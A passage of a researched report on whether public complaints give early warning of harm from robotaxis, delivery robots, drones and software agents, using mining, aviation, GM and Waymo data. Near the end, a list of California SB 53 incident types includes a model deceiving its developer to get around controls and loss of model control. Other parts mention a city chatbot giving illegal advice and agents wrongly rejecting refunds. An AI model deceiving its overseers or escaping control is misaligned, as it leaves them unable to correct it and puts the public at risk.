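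The triangle holds that minor incidents far outnumber serious ones and that both have the same causes. The first claim can be true without the second. If 300 people a year bump into desks in an office and one is electrocuted, the numbers fit the triangle, but padding the desks won't prevent electrocutions.

Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check his ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

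| Event in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Dangerous event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, every kind of event predicted deaths. But a mine with ten times as many workers will have more sprains and more deaths even if each hour of work is no more dangerous, just as a larger robotaxi fleet will have more complaints and more crashes. After the adjustment, most of the effect disappeared. The adjustment may remove too much, because longer hours also produce more minor events. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the unadjusted and adjusted results as upper and lower limits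 in *Heinrich Revisited*.

The events without injury still had a small effect, and the odds of a death were about 22% higher after ten of them. But these events were not trivial. A mine must report an unplanned roof fall, an explosion or a worker trapped for half an hour even if nobody is hurt. The closest robotaxi equivalent is a car stopping just short of an open trench, rather than honking in a parking lot.

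Moore and colleagues also broke the events down by cause, and the causes of deaths look very different from the causes of minor events.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries needing only medical treatment | Share of events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 15% | Under 0.3% |
| Roof falls | 9% | 4% | 73% |
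| Handling materials | Under 1.4% | 35% | Under 0.3% |

Teaching everyone at a mine to lift properly could cut minor injuries by a third but prevent almost no deaths. A mine that addressed each of its near misses would spend most of its effort on roofs, even though haulage accidents killed three times as many people.

Earlier research is divided on whether minor and severe events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found the same causes and another that found different ones. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work by Marshall and colleagues that supports Heinrich's theory for workplace accidents.

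A study of seven multinational companies suggests a way to reconcile these results. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that researchers read accounts of injuries and near misses and judged that about 21% could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone if repeated. In a sample of 90 cases, 42% of those with serious potential involved a breakdown in life-saving rules and programs, while none of the others did. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because a researcher who reads that someone was working high above the ground is more likely to rate the case as potentially serious.

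Even so, the study makes a good case for sorting minor events by what they could have led to, instead of counting them all equally. In an injury log, a foot broken by stepping on a rock looks the same as one broken by a forklift. Complaint logs have the same problem, so they need a separate entry for possible harm.

### Incidents and deaths in aviation

Major US airlines with more nonfatal incidents and accidents had, if anything, a lower passenger death risk from January 1990 to March 1996. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) reports correlations with death risk of −0.10 for incidents per flight and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major airlines while the death risk fell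 by two-thirds.

This is weaker evidence against the triangle than it looks, because fatal accidents were rare. The large national airlines had only 15 between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang calculate that luck could plausibly explain why some airlines did worse than others. If the differences in death risk were mostly luck, no incident count could have predicted them. Airlines whose crews report more incidents may also fix more problems.

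Reports can also follow accidents instead of preceding them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) summarizes work by Gao and colleagues, who modeled voluntary safety reports and accidents in US commercial aviation over time. They found that accidents "Granger-cause" reports, meaning that the number of reports can be forecast better from past accidents and past reports together than from past reports alone. This establishes an order in time but not causation, although a likely explanation is that people pay more attention after an accident.

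The finding doesn't rule out that reports also predict accidents. But if a widely covered robotaxi crash prompts a surge of complaints and a second crash follows, an analyst could easily mistake the public's reaction to the first crash for a warning of the second.

Voluntary reports also cover some kinds of error better than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 reports by European airline pilots and found that the number of reports depended on the type of error, with poor decisions offering especially few chances to learn. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said they held back reports for fear of blame and career damage. A resident who complains about a robotaxi doesn't have that worry. However, Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that people must believe someone will respond for voluntary reporting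 to work, and this applies to residents as much as to pilots.

Aviation also has a recent case in which near misses did point to a disaster. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reported that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times from October 2021 through December 2024. In 85 of those encounters, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

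NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyze them sufficiently or act in time. The FAA also did not make changes that local air traffic controllers had recommended. The probable cause NTSB gave includes the failure to review the available data regularly.

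The near misses in Washington were informative because they had the same cause as the collision, a helicopter route that ran underneath a landing path. A close encounter there differed from a collision mainly by a few hundred feet. Barnett and Wang's incident rates, by contrast, combined every kind of incident an airline had. This is a reason to track each failure mode separately for robotaxis rather than watch the total number of complaints.

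### The ignition switch

General Motors' faulty ignition switch shows how a seemingly minor complaint can have a deadly cause. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. For years, owners complained to the company and NHTSA that their cars stalled.

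GM's engineers treated the stalls as a customer convenience issue. In 2005 the company advised dealers to have owners take heavy items off their key rings. It did not begin a recall until February 2014. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had relevant evidence but did not connect it. In 2007 an official there proposed an investigation because airbags had failed to open in fatal crashes. A review panel saw no clear trend and turned the proposal down. Complaints about stalling seemed unrelated, since few people at the agency realized that when a car stalled this way, its airbags might not open either.

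A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that a single employee first reviewed the hundreds of complaints the agency received each day and set aside about 90% of them. With only seconds for each complaint, that employee had little chance of connecting a stall with an airbag problem.

The minor failure and the fatal one shared a cause, but a better count of stalls would not have revealed it, because someone had to know what else the switch controlled. Cities have the same problem with robotaxis. They can see that a car has stopped but not which other functions have stopped with it. When the same kind of stall keeps recurring, the most useful question to ask the operator may be what else fails at the same time.

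Complaints about sudden braking in Teslas were also numerous and consistent, but NHTSA linked them to no crashes or injuries. An official could not have determined from the number of complaints alone which of the two defects was deadly.

### Smells, rats and food poisoning

Cities have had more success using complaints to protect public health. Starting in 2005, New Yorkers occasionally called 311 about a smell of maple syrup in Manhattan. Officials compared the locations of the calls with the direction of the wind, and in 2009 they traced the smell to a New Jersey plant that processed fenugreek seeds. Balachandar and colleagues found that complaints also help to locate rats.

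Food poisoning is closer to an early-warning problem, because one sick diner may be the first of many. In 2012 and 2013, New York's health department worked with Columbia University researchers to search about 294,000 Yelp restaurant reviews for signs of illness. They found 468 that described a likely and apparently recent case. People had reported only 3% of those illnesses to the city. By following up on the reviews, the department discovered three unreported outbreaks that had sickened 16 people.

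The complaints in these examples described a harm or gave direct evidence of its cause. The smell was itself the problem, and a diner's illness is direct evidence of contamination that can make the next diner ill. Inspectors could also check the plant or the kitchen. Complaints about honking or blocked driveways also describe the harm itself. Using a complaint about a stall to predict a collision requires the further assumption that minor problems lead to different and worse ones, which the health department never had to assume.

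### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxi complaints do not seem to predict crashes in general. Complaints have risen in Austin, and Waymo's parking tickets per mile have risen in San Francisco, yet the crash record is good.

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company has a stake in the result, but it uses crash reports from the federal database and publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the analysis.

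The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Operators have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the federal report on each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, including the doubtful cases. The researchers then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records from Arizona, California and Texas. In the table, the figures for 2021–2024 are from this study, and those through June 2026 are from Waymo.

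| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, through June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Any crash worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The two studies define injury crashes differently, so their injury rates are not comparable, but the reductions are almost the same. Teoh and colleagues found less of an advantage in some places. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of crashes worth reporting was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had just two such crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this estimate is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger and more recent data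 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

Waymo's figures also allow a rough test of Heinrich's idea of a fixed ratio. They imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious, or about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. Waymo had about 183, three of them serious, or 61 for each serious one. At the human ratio, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes, and three or fewer would then occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A count of minor crashes is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious ones when the driver changes from a person to a computer.

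### Why complaints can rise while crash rates stay low

Complaints rose partly because Waymo drove more. Its mileage in Austin grew much faster than complaints did, so complaints per mile probably fell.

Waymo's parking tickets also rose per mile, so growth alone doesn't explain the increase. The cars may have parked worse, or officers may have ticketed them more. About 80% of Waymo's Bay Area miles date from after 2024, when its tickets per mile were more than twice the 2024 level. Its injury-crash rate in San Francisco over the whole period, which mostly reflects those later miles, was still 90% below the human rate.

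Crash comparisons also leave out most of what residents complain about. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records of human crashes list only the vehicles that were hit. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count against the robotaxi. A delayed ambulance does not count either, because there was no crash.

More cautious driving can increase complaints while reducing collisions. Suppose an operator changes its software so that cars stop sooner when they are unsure what is ahead. The cars might hit fewer people but block more buses. Complaints would then rise, and a city that treated the increase as a warning of collisions would think the risk had grown when it had fallen.

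### A wider definition of safety

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that the problem is how engineers define "safe". They start with ISO 26262, a widely used safety standard for car electronics, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and limits harm to physical injury or damage to people from a malfunction. By that definition, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine because its software is designed to stop when unsure has not malfunctioned. The stop may lower the risk of a crash while raising the risk to whoever is waiting for the firefighters.

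Koopman and Widen see gaps of this kind wherever a standard assumes that a human is in charge. A human driver is supposed to notice when conditions are too dangerous to continue, make way for emergency crews and obey traffic law. Without a human driver, the vehicle has to do all of this, so these duties belong in the definition of safety. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. But it leaves much of the decision about what is acceptably safe to whoever writes the vehicle's safety case, normally the developer.

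Koopman and Widen also object to using an average as the only test. A fleet could reduce injuries overall while moving some of the risk onto particular people. Of 74 robotaxi interference incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Koopman and Widen also note that when NHTSA looks for defects, it has traditionally looked for specific dangerous behavior rather than weighing a vehicle's overall record. That is why it could pursue Waymo over its cars' behavior around school buses while the company's crash rate was far below that of human drivers.

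Although their figures favor Waymo, Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Operators can reply that obstructions affect a tiny share of trips, while the reduction in crashes is large. Austin logged 157 complaints between December 2024 and March 2026, while Waymo drove roughly 15 million miles there, which is about ten complaints per million miles. If a typical trip is five miles, that is one complaint per 20,000 trips. Even if residents and city staff reported only 3% of incidents, there would be one incident in about 600 trips. Waymo also had about 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles in Austin than human drivers would have had, or one avoided for every four complaints, a tradeoff most people would probably accept.

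The argument that fewer crashes outweigh obstructions is less convincing when incidents cluster, as they did during the December 2025 blackout, because a yearly average obscures such days. The city also doesn't have to accept this trade-off, since an operator can often fix an obstruction without increasing crashes.

It is also unclear how much harm the obstructions do. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 fire department incidents injured anyone. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because if one such incident in 50 caused harm, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in 74. It is also hard to prove that a patient would have recovered if the ambulance had come two minutes sooner.

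The wider definition has its own weakness because it lacks a human baseline. People also double-park, block fire engines and drive into closed streets, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the mistakes on their list. No city counts those events per mile, so nobody can say whether robotaxis obstruct traffic more than the cars they replace.

### Which failures could turn serious

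One way to judge a minor failure is to ask what would have to change for it to seriously hurt someone. If the only thing missing was a person in the way, the failure deserves attention even if it is rare. If it would also take a second, unrelated fault, the complaint is weak evidence of danger. No one has measured how often each kind of robotaxi failure leads to injury, so the ratings below are judgments based on how the failures work.

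| What the resident reports | What would have to change | Link to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes a stopped school bus | A child steps into the road | Strong |
| Car drives into a closed street or work zone | A worker or an open trench is in its path | Strong |
| Car stops beside a bike lane to let passengers out | A cyclist arrives as a door opens | Strong |
| Car doesn't slow down in a crowd | Someone steps out too late for the car to stop | Plausible, although the car may have been tracking everyone |
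| Car stops in a fast or poorly lit lane | The driver behind fails to brake | Plausible, and much weaker on a slow street |
| Car blocks an ambulance or fire engine | The emergency is urgent and there is no quick way around | Plausible, but crash data would not show it |
| Car stalls on a quiet street | A different fault occurs, or an emergency vehicle needs to pass | Weak |
| Cars honk at night or get street-cleaning tickets | A different fault occurs | None known |

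The ratings apply to behavior a witness can see. As the ignition switch case shows, a weak link between a minor failure and serious harm may look stronger once an engineer explains the cause. A stall on a quiet street, for example, would move up the table if the operator found that the same fault also delayed braking.

Some dangerous failures have no minor version that a resident would recognize. Examples include the Cruise defect that caused a car to drag a pedestrian and the Waymo defect that let cars drive into floodwater. For failures like these, a lack of complaints is no evidence that the cars are safe.

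## Delivery robots, drones and software agents

Robotaxis are unusually easy for strangers to report. A bystander can make a useful report about an autonomous system only under four conditions:

- The system is visible, so people who aren't using it can see that a machine is acting.
- The failure is recognizable without inside knowledge.
- The witness can name the operator or give details that identify it.
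- Some office has the job of taking the report.

Complaints can give early warning when people can see that a system is failing, know that it is autonomous, and have an office that handles their complaints. A Waymo stalled in a San Francisco bus lane meets all three conditions. Often no office handles complaints about sidewalk delivery robots. Delivery drones seldom look broken, even when they bother people. A software agent can fail every condition, because the person it harms may never learn that an AI was involved.

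### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

In April 2026 a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia. It came at her once or twice more before she walked away with a scratch. The robot weighed about 150 pounds and belonged to Avride, which makes deliveries for Uber Eats. She needed about ten phone calls and half a day to find someone to report it to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026).

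When a woman reported an incident involving a delivery robot in Philadelphia, Uber's representative didn't seem to know that the robots were in the city. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she said she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau told her it hadn't handled this kind of incident before and sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. The city's 311 line suggested she file a police report.

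She needed to contact the state transportation department, PennDOT, which oversees the robots and takes complaints by email. Companies must report incidents to PennDOT within 24 hours. Avride reported this incident, the first on record in Pennsylvania, so the state had a record of the collision without hearing from her. But an operator can only report what it notices and regards as an incident. A robot may force a wheelchair user off the curb without touching anyone, and its log could show an ordinary trip.

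No federal record fills that gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested trying NHTSA, which replied that a slow robot traveling mostly on sidewalks isn't a motor vehicle and pointed to state and local authorities. These robots have no federal crash file that complaints could precede.

### Chicago's unofficial complaint form

Coco Robotics began delivering food in Chicago in late 2024, and Serve Robotics added 50 robots in September 2025. When the city approved the pilot program, officials expected to check 311 for complaints when evaluating it, Smart Cities Dive reported. But the city didn't create a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026).

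By then Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, had started a petition to pause the program, with a field for describing incidents. It had more than 350 incident reports by December 8, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), while the alderman of one ward in the pilot had "only received a handful of questions." Over 900 people had used the field by mid-February, according to the petition's page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025). By May the field had more than 1,000 entries.

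The entries most often described obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Some described trouble for people using wheelchairs, walkers or crutches, and others described collisions. A few mentioned robots interfering with emergency vehicles.

These entries can't serve as an incident count, because some express only general worries and the form belongs to a campaign to pause the robots. The official figures have the opposite weakness, because they come from the companies. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that Coco and Serve told the city of "just a handful" of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. Some of those incidents happened to the robots themselves. One had to be recovered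 from a canal, and three others ended up flipped over.

By comparison, West Hollywood's robot program had logged more than 31,000 deliveries by February 2024, averaging 0.74 miles, and had received seven complaints, according to WEHOonline (2024). In the table, "a handful" means five.

| Source | Reports | Miles | Miles per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reports to Chicago, 2025 | About 5 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
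| Complaints to West Hollywood | 7 | 23,000 | 3,300 |
| Chicago petition, to December 8, 2025 | 350 | 30,000 | 86 |

The 38-fold gap in reports between Chicago and West Hollywood probably overstates the difference in how the robots behaved, because Robertson had sought out reports in Chicago by handing out flyers in his neighborhood. The gap between the Chicago petition and the companies' reports is harder to dismiss. Even if only one petition entry in five described a real event, the petition would still contain 14 times as many incidents as the companies reported. Part of this gap comes from how an incident is defined, because a robot parked across a sidewalk is an incident to someone on crutches but may not count as one under a permit that requires companies to report injuries.

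Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. One of Chicago's two counts is 70 times the other, and the true number could be higher than both, because many people who encountered a robot will never have heard of the petition.

Residents and companies can describe the same injury differently. A Lincoln Park resident said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

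### Two broken bus shelters

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was hurt. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for the two crashes, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), dated March 24.

Residents had been reporting collisions since at least November, about four months earlier. The petition counts as a warning if the problem is defined broadly as robots running into things on the sidewalk, but not if it is defined narrowly as robots failing to detect glass, which no known entry describes. A city official who had read every entry could have asked the companies about people and wheelchairs, but would have had no reason to ask about bus shelters.

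A witness would have classified both crashes as the same failure mode, but the companies gave different causes. Serve said that three sensors had failed at once, and it changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Coco said that poor light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote driver had chosen to steer through the shelter, and it retrained its remote staff. Serve's software change would not have addressed the causes Coco gave.

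The number of machines in a complaint can help identify the cause. On August 31, 2026, a runner filmed several Coco robots bunched together on a Chicago sidewalk. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot may have been working properly, so a report that mentioned only one of them would not have revealed the problem.

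Firefighters see failures that an operator's data might not show. In Jersey City, a delivery robot rolled into the scene of a fire and searched for a way through. The crew moved a ladder and a hose line out of its way, and it drove on, according to 1st Responder News. In the company's data, this trip could have looked like a short delay. The robot's logistics manager said it would have recognized a traffic cone and stayed out.

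### What cities did about the robots

A single report has sometimes been enough to prompt restrictions on delivery robots. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship robots after a student who used a wheelchair tweeted that one was partly blocking a curb ramp, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (Carey, 2021) reports that Toronto barred robots from sidewalks and bike lanes after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns. Neither decision required an incident rate per mile. A robot that blocks a curb ramp even once may force someone in a wheelchair to turn back.

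In Chicago's 1st Ward, Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let delivery robot companies expand after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with the plan, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). People who dislike the robots had more reason to answer, but the survey is still good evidence that many residents didn't want them, although it provides little evidence about how the robots fail.

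Los Angeles planned for complaints earlier. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices V1.0 Application* lists integration with MyLA311, the city's complaint system, among the items a company must provide. Complaints give early warning only if someone analyzes them, but a September 2025 council motion, Hernandez (2025), noted that the city had not reassessed the results of its robot pilot since adopting it. Serve meanwhile grew from two Los Angeles neighborhoods in 2023 to 40, with 500 robots, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*.

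Chicago may face the same difficulty with its new category. Its 311 system receives 2.2 to 2.3 million requests a year. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (February 2026) found that departments classified duplicate complaints inconsistently and that 311 had too few staff for deeper analysis. City departments also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve. Robertson's petition asks the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings, which would let residents compare the companies' incidents with their own.

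By January 2026, some people had also used the petition's incident field to express concern about surveillance, which a city looking only for malfunctions would set aside. That October, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy* (2026) reported on two class actions accusing the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. The residents had raised their concern months before this report, but they could see only that the robots had cameras, not what the companies did with the pictures, so their complaints don't help establish whether the allegation is true.

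### Drones over College Station

Amazon's drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, drew complaints about noise. Mark Smith, a retired engineer, said a drone emerged about 800 feet from his garden several times an hour. He compared the noise to a neighbor running a leaf blower all day, according to UAS Vision's *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon's Delivery Drones in Texas*. Like the Waymos that honked at each other in a parking lot, these drones caused harm through their noise while working as designed.

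The only count of complainants comes from a trade site, DroneVideos, whose *Will Amazon's Long-Delayed Drone Service Finally Prove Airworthy?* reports that some two dozen people objected at a council meeting. That is about one in 5,000 of the city's residents, a misleading rate because most of the roughly 125,000 residents didn't live near the launch site. The number of homes under the flight paths would be a better denominator.

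Residents could hear the drones and knew whose they were, but no local office had power over the flights. In May 2024 Amazon asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it fly 469 times a day instead of 200, according to Fortune (2024). Over a twelve-hour day, that would mean a flight about every minute and a half instead of every three and a half minutes. In July the mayor passed on the residents' complaints in a letter. The City of College Station said it supported Amazon's efforts but asked for a delay until the company had done more to reduce the noise. In September the FAA issued *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024), which found that Amazon's amended operations would have no significant environmental impact.

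The complaints may have had more effect on the company than on the regulator. By March 2025 Amazon had reduced its flights and was looking for another site in the city, according to The Verge's *This town is sick of Amazon's droning*. According to UAS Vision's headline, the complaints grounded the drones, but heise online's *How a town in Texas is fighting back against Amazon's delivery drones* attributes the pause to a necessary update. An update would explain the pause but not the search for a new site, which the complaints probably influenced. Amazon also introduced a quieter drone, the MK30, though the timing alone doesn't show that the complaints prompted it.

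Noise complaints are easier to check than most robotaxi failures because anyone with a sound meter can do it without the operator's data, but the sound measured has to come from the drones. The Verge corrected a story that included a video supposedly showing the drones exceeding 71 decibels. A resident had made the video as a simulation, using the sound of a chainsaw. A test by the city had measured 47 to 61 decibels, and 71 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud as 61.

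A city can learn little about a drone's crash risk from noise complaints. A person on the ground can't see that a drone has lost a sensor or strayed slightly from its route, and a drone that is about to fail may sound normal.

### When nobody sees the machine

A software agent takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with little or no human oversight. If a store uses one to handle refunds and it rejects a valid claim, the customer sees only a rejection, which could just as well have come from an employee or a strict policy. Such an error is harder to notice than a car stopped at a green light, because people who don't know the rules can't easily tell a wrong decision from a right one.

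A customer who suspects an AI was involved may still not know which company built it, because the store may have bought the agent from a software firm that uses another company's model. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three providers of the underlying models account for over 80% of deployments. One fault can therefore recur across many businesses, much as a fault in Waymo's software can recur across its fleet, but the complaints would go to different places.

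To see how much this delays a warning, suppose a faulty model causes 100 wrongful rejections a week, spread evenly over 50 stores, and 3% of the customers complain.

| Who receives the complaints | Complaints a week | Average wait for the third |
|---|---|---|
| Each store separately | 0.06 | 50 weeks |
| One office for all 50 stores | 3 | 1 week |

For most of a year, each store would see only an occasional unhappy customer, while an office that pooled their complaints could notice a pattern within about a week. Robotaxi complaints are easier to pool because a city can receive all the reports about its own streets.

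### The nearest equivalents to 311

Someone who believes that a company's AI has treated them unfairly can complain to a consumer protection agency, as they could about any business. The customer doesn't need to know how the software works, but someone has to recognize what the complaint is about, which can be difficult. In Gordon-Washington's case, Pennsylvania's bureau had trouble categorizing a complaint about a 150-pound robot that had hit someone.

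Cities generally have no authority over software, but they can change their own chatbots. New York launched one for business owners in 2023. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that it was giving illegal advice, such as telling employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It was obvious who ran the chatbot, but an employer who asked about tips because they didn't know the law had no way to tell that the answer was wrong. Reporters found the errors by asking questions whose answers they could check.

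Outside researchers can test commercial models and report the flaws they find to the developer. Their reports can be more precise than a complaint because a researcher can often repeat the failure and record the exact input. But the reports go to the company whose product is at fault, and the public may never see them. They also depend on what researchers think to test, whereas a complaint line can turn up problems nobody thought to look for.

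Governments have begun to require incident reports, mostly from companies. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. As of May 2026, the only other jurisdictions they found with AI-specific reporting duties were California and New York, whose law takes effect in 2027.

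California's SB 53 is the closest on paper to a public complaint line. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for frontier developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident." A report must include the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

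Few members of the public will ever have anything to report. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
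- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only people inside the company are likely to see the last of these. The others involve serious harm, so a report would come after the event that an early warning is meant to prevent. The law doesn't cover wrongly rejected refunds, even ten thousand of them. The office's first yearly summary of incidents, due in 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated.

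### What needs a machine in the street

Anyone can file a 311 complaint without a lawyer or a financial loss. Complaints go to the city rather than the company at fault, and staff can forward those that reach the wrong office. A public agency could offer the same features for complaints about software.

Other features rely on a physical machine, and software would need substitutes.

| What 311 gets from the street | A possible substitute for software |
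|---|---|
| Anyone can see that no human is driving | A notice that an AI made the decision or wrote the message |
| A logo or license plate identifies the operator | A code for the business, the agent and the model version |
| Time and place locate the event in the operator's logs | A transaction number |
| A second witness or a camera can confirm the event | A saved copy of the exchange |
| The city has a stake in its own streets | A regulator with authority over the product |

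Some of the substitutes would work better than the originals. Avride's robots already carry a QR code and a phone number for contacting the company. A code in an agent's message could lead straight to the right log entry, unlike a description such as "Downtown Austin, during the festival."

Fifty people may walk past a stalled robotaxi, and only one of them has to report it. Software agents have no good substitute for these passersby. When an agent rejects a refund, the only witness outside the company is usually the customer, who wants the money and may be wrong about deserving it. When an agent sends a customer's records to the wrong address, there may be no witness outside the company.

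Employees who work alongside software agents could supply some of the missing reports. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymized database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Like pilots, employees who regularly correct an agent's mistakes can recognize near misses that customers would not notice. Unlike passersby, though, they may need protection from employers who don't want reports filed.

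## How operators can check reports against their own data

Suppose a San Francisco resident reports that a Waymo crossed double yellow lines to pass a stopped city bus at about 5:40 on a Tuesday evening, and names the street corner. The city can log the complaint and look for similar ones, but it can't find out exactly what the car did. Waymo's cars record their own driving, so the company can check what happened.

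### From the complaint to the log

Waymo first has to identify the car, and a license plate is enough to do that. Without one, an engineer might check every Waymo that passed the corner between 5:25 and 5:55, because witnesses get times wrong. If one passes every four minutes, that makes seven or eight cars. If the resident remembers only "Tuesday evening", there are about 60 cars to check over four hours, but software can quickly pick out any that crossed the center line.

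The operator can then use the log to answer questions the resident couldn't. In a 2026 inquiry into driving near schools, NHTSA asked for video alongside the path the software had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, and the car's speed, according to Waymo's reply. NHTSA also asked when each car had requested remote help. For the bus complaint, such records would show how long the car was over the line, whether anyone was coming the other way, and whether a remote assistant had approved the maneuver.

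Rejecting a report takes more care. If a search finds no Waymo that crossed the line, the resident may have the wrong day or may have seen another company's car. Finding no match is therefore different from finding that the car stayed in its lane. The software may also have mislabeled the bus, so a search for buses would miss the event and someone would have to watch the video.

### Searching the rest of the fleet

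Once Waymo has confirmed one event, it can look for others like it. Researchers call this scenario mining, and *RefAV* (2025) introduced a test of it with 10,000 descriptions in plain English. The software has to determine whether the described event occurs in a driving log, when it starts and ends, and which road users take part (*SMc2f*, 2026). In RefAV's method, a language model turns the description into a short program built from ready-made checks. For the bus complaint, the program might look for a stationary bus and a car that started behind it, crossed a double yellow line, and ended up in front of it.

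Each check can fail. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) notes that "passing" and "overtaking" may imply different conditions, and that tracking software sometimes loses an object and later assigns it a new identity. If that happened to the bus halfway through the maneuver, the program would not find one bus that the car was first behind and then ahead of, so it would miss the event.

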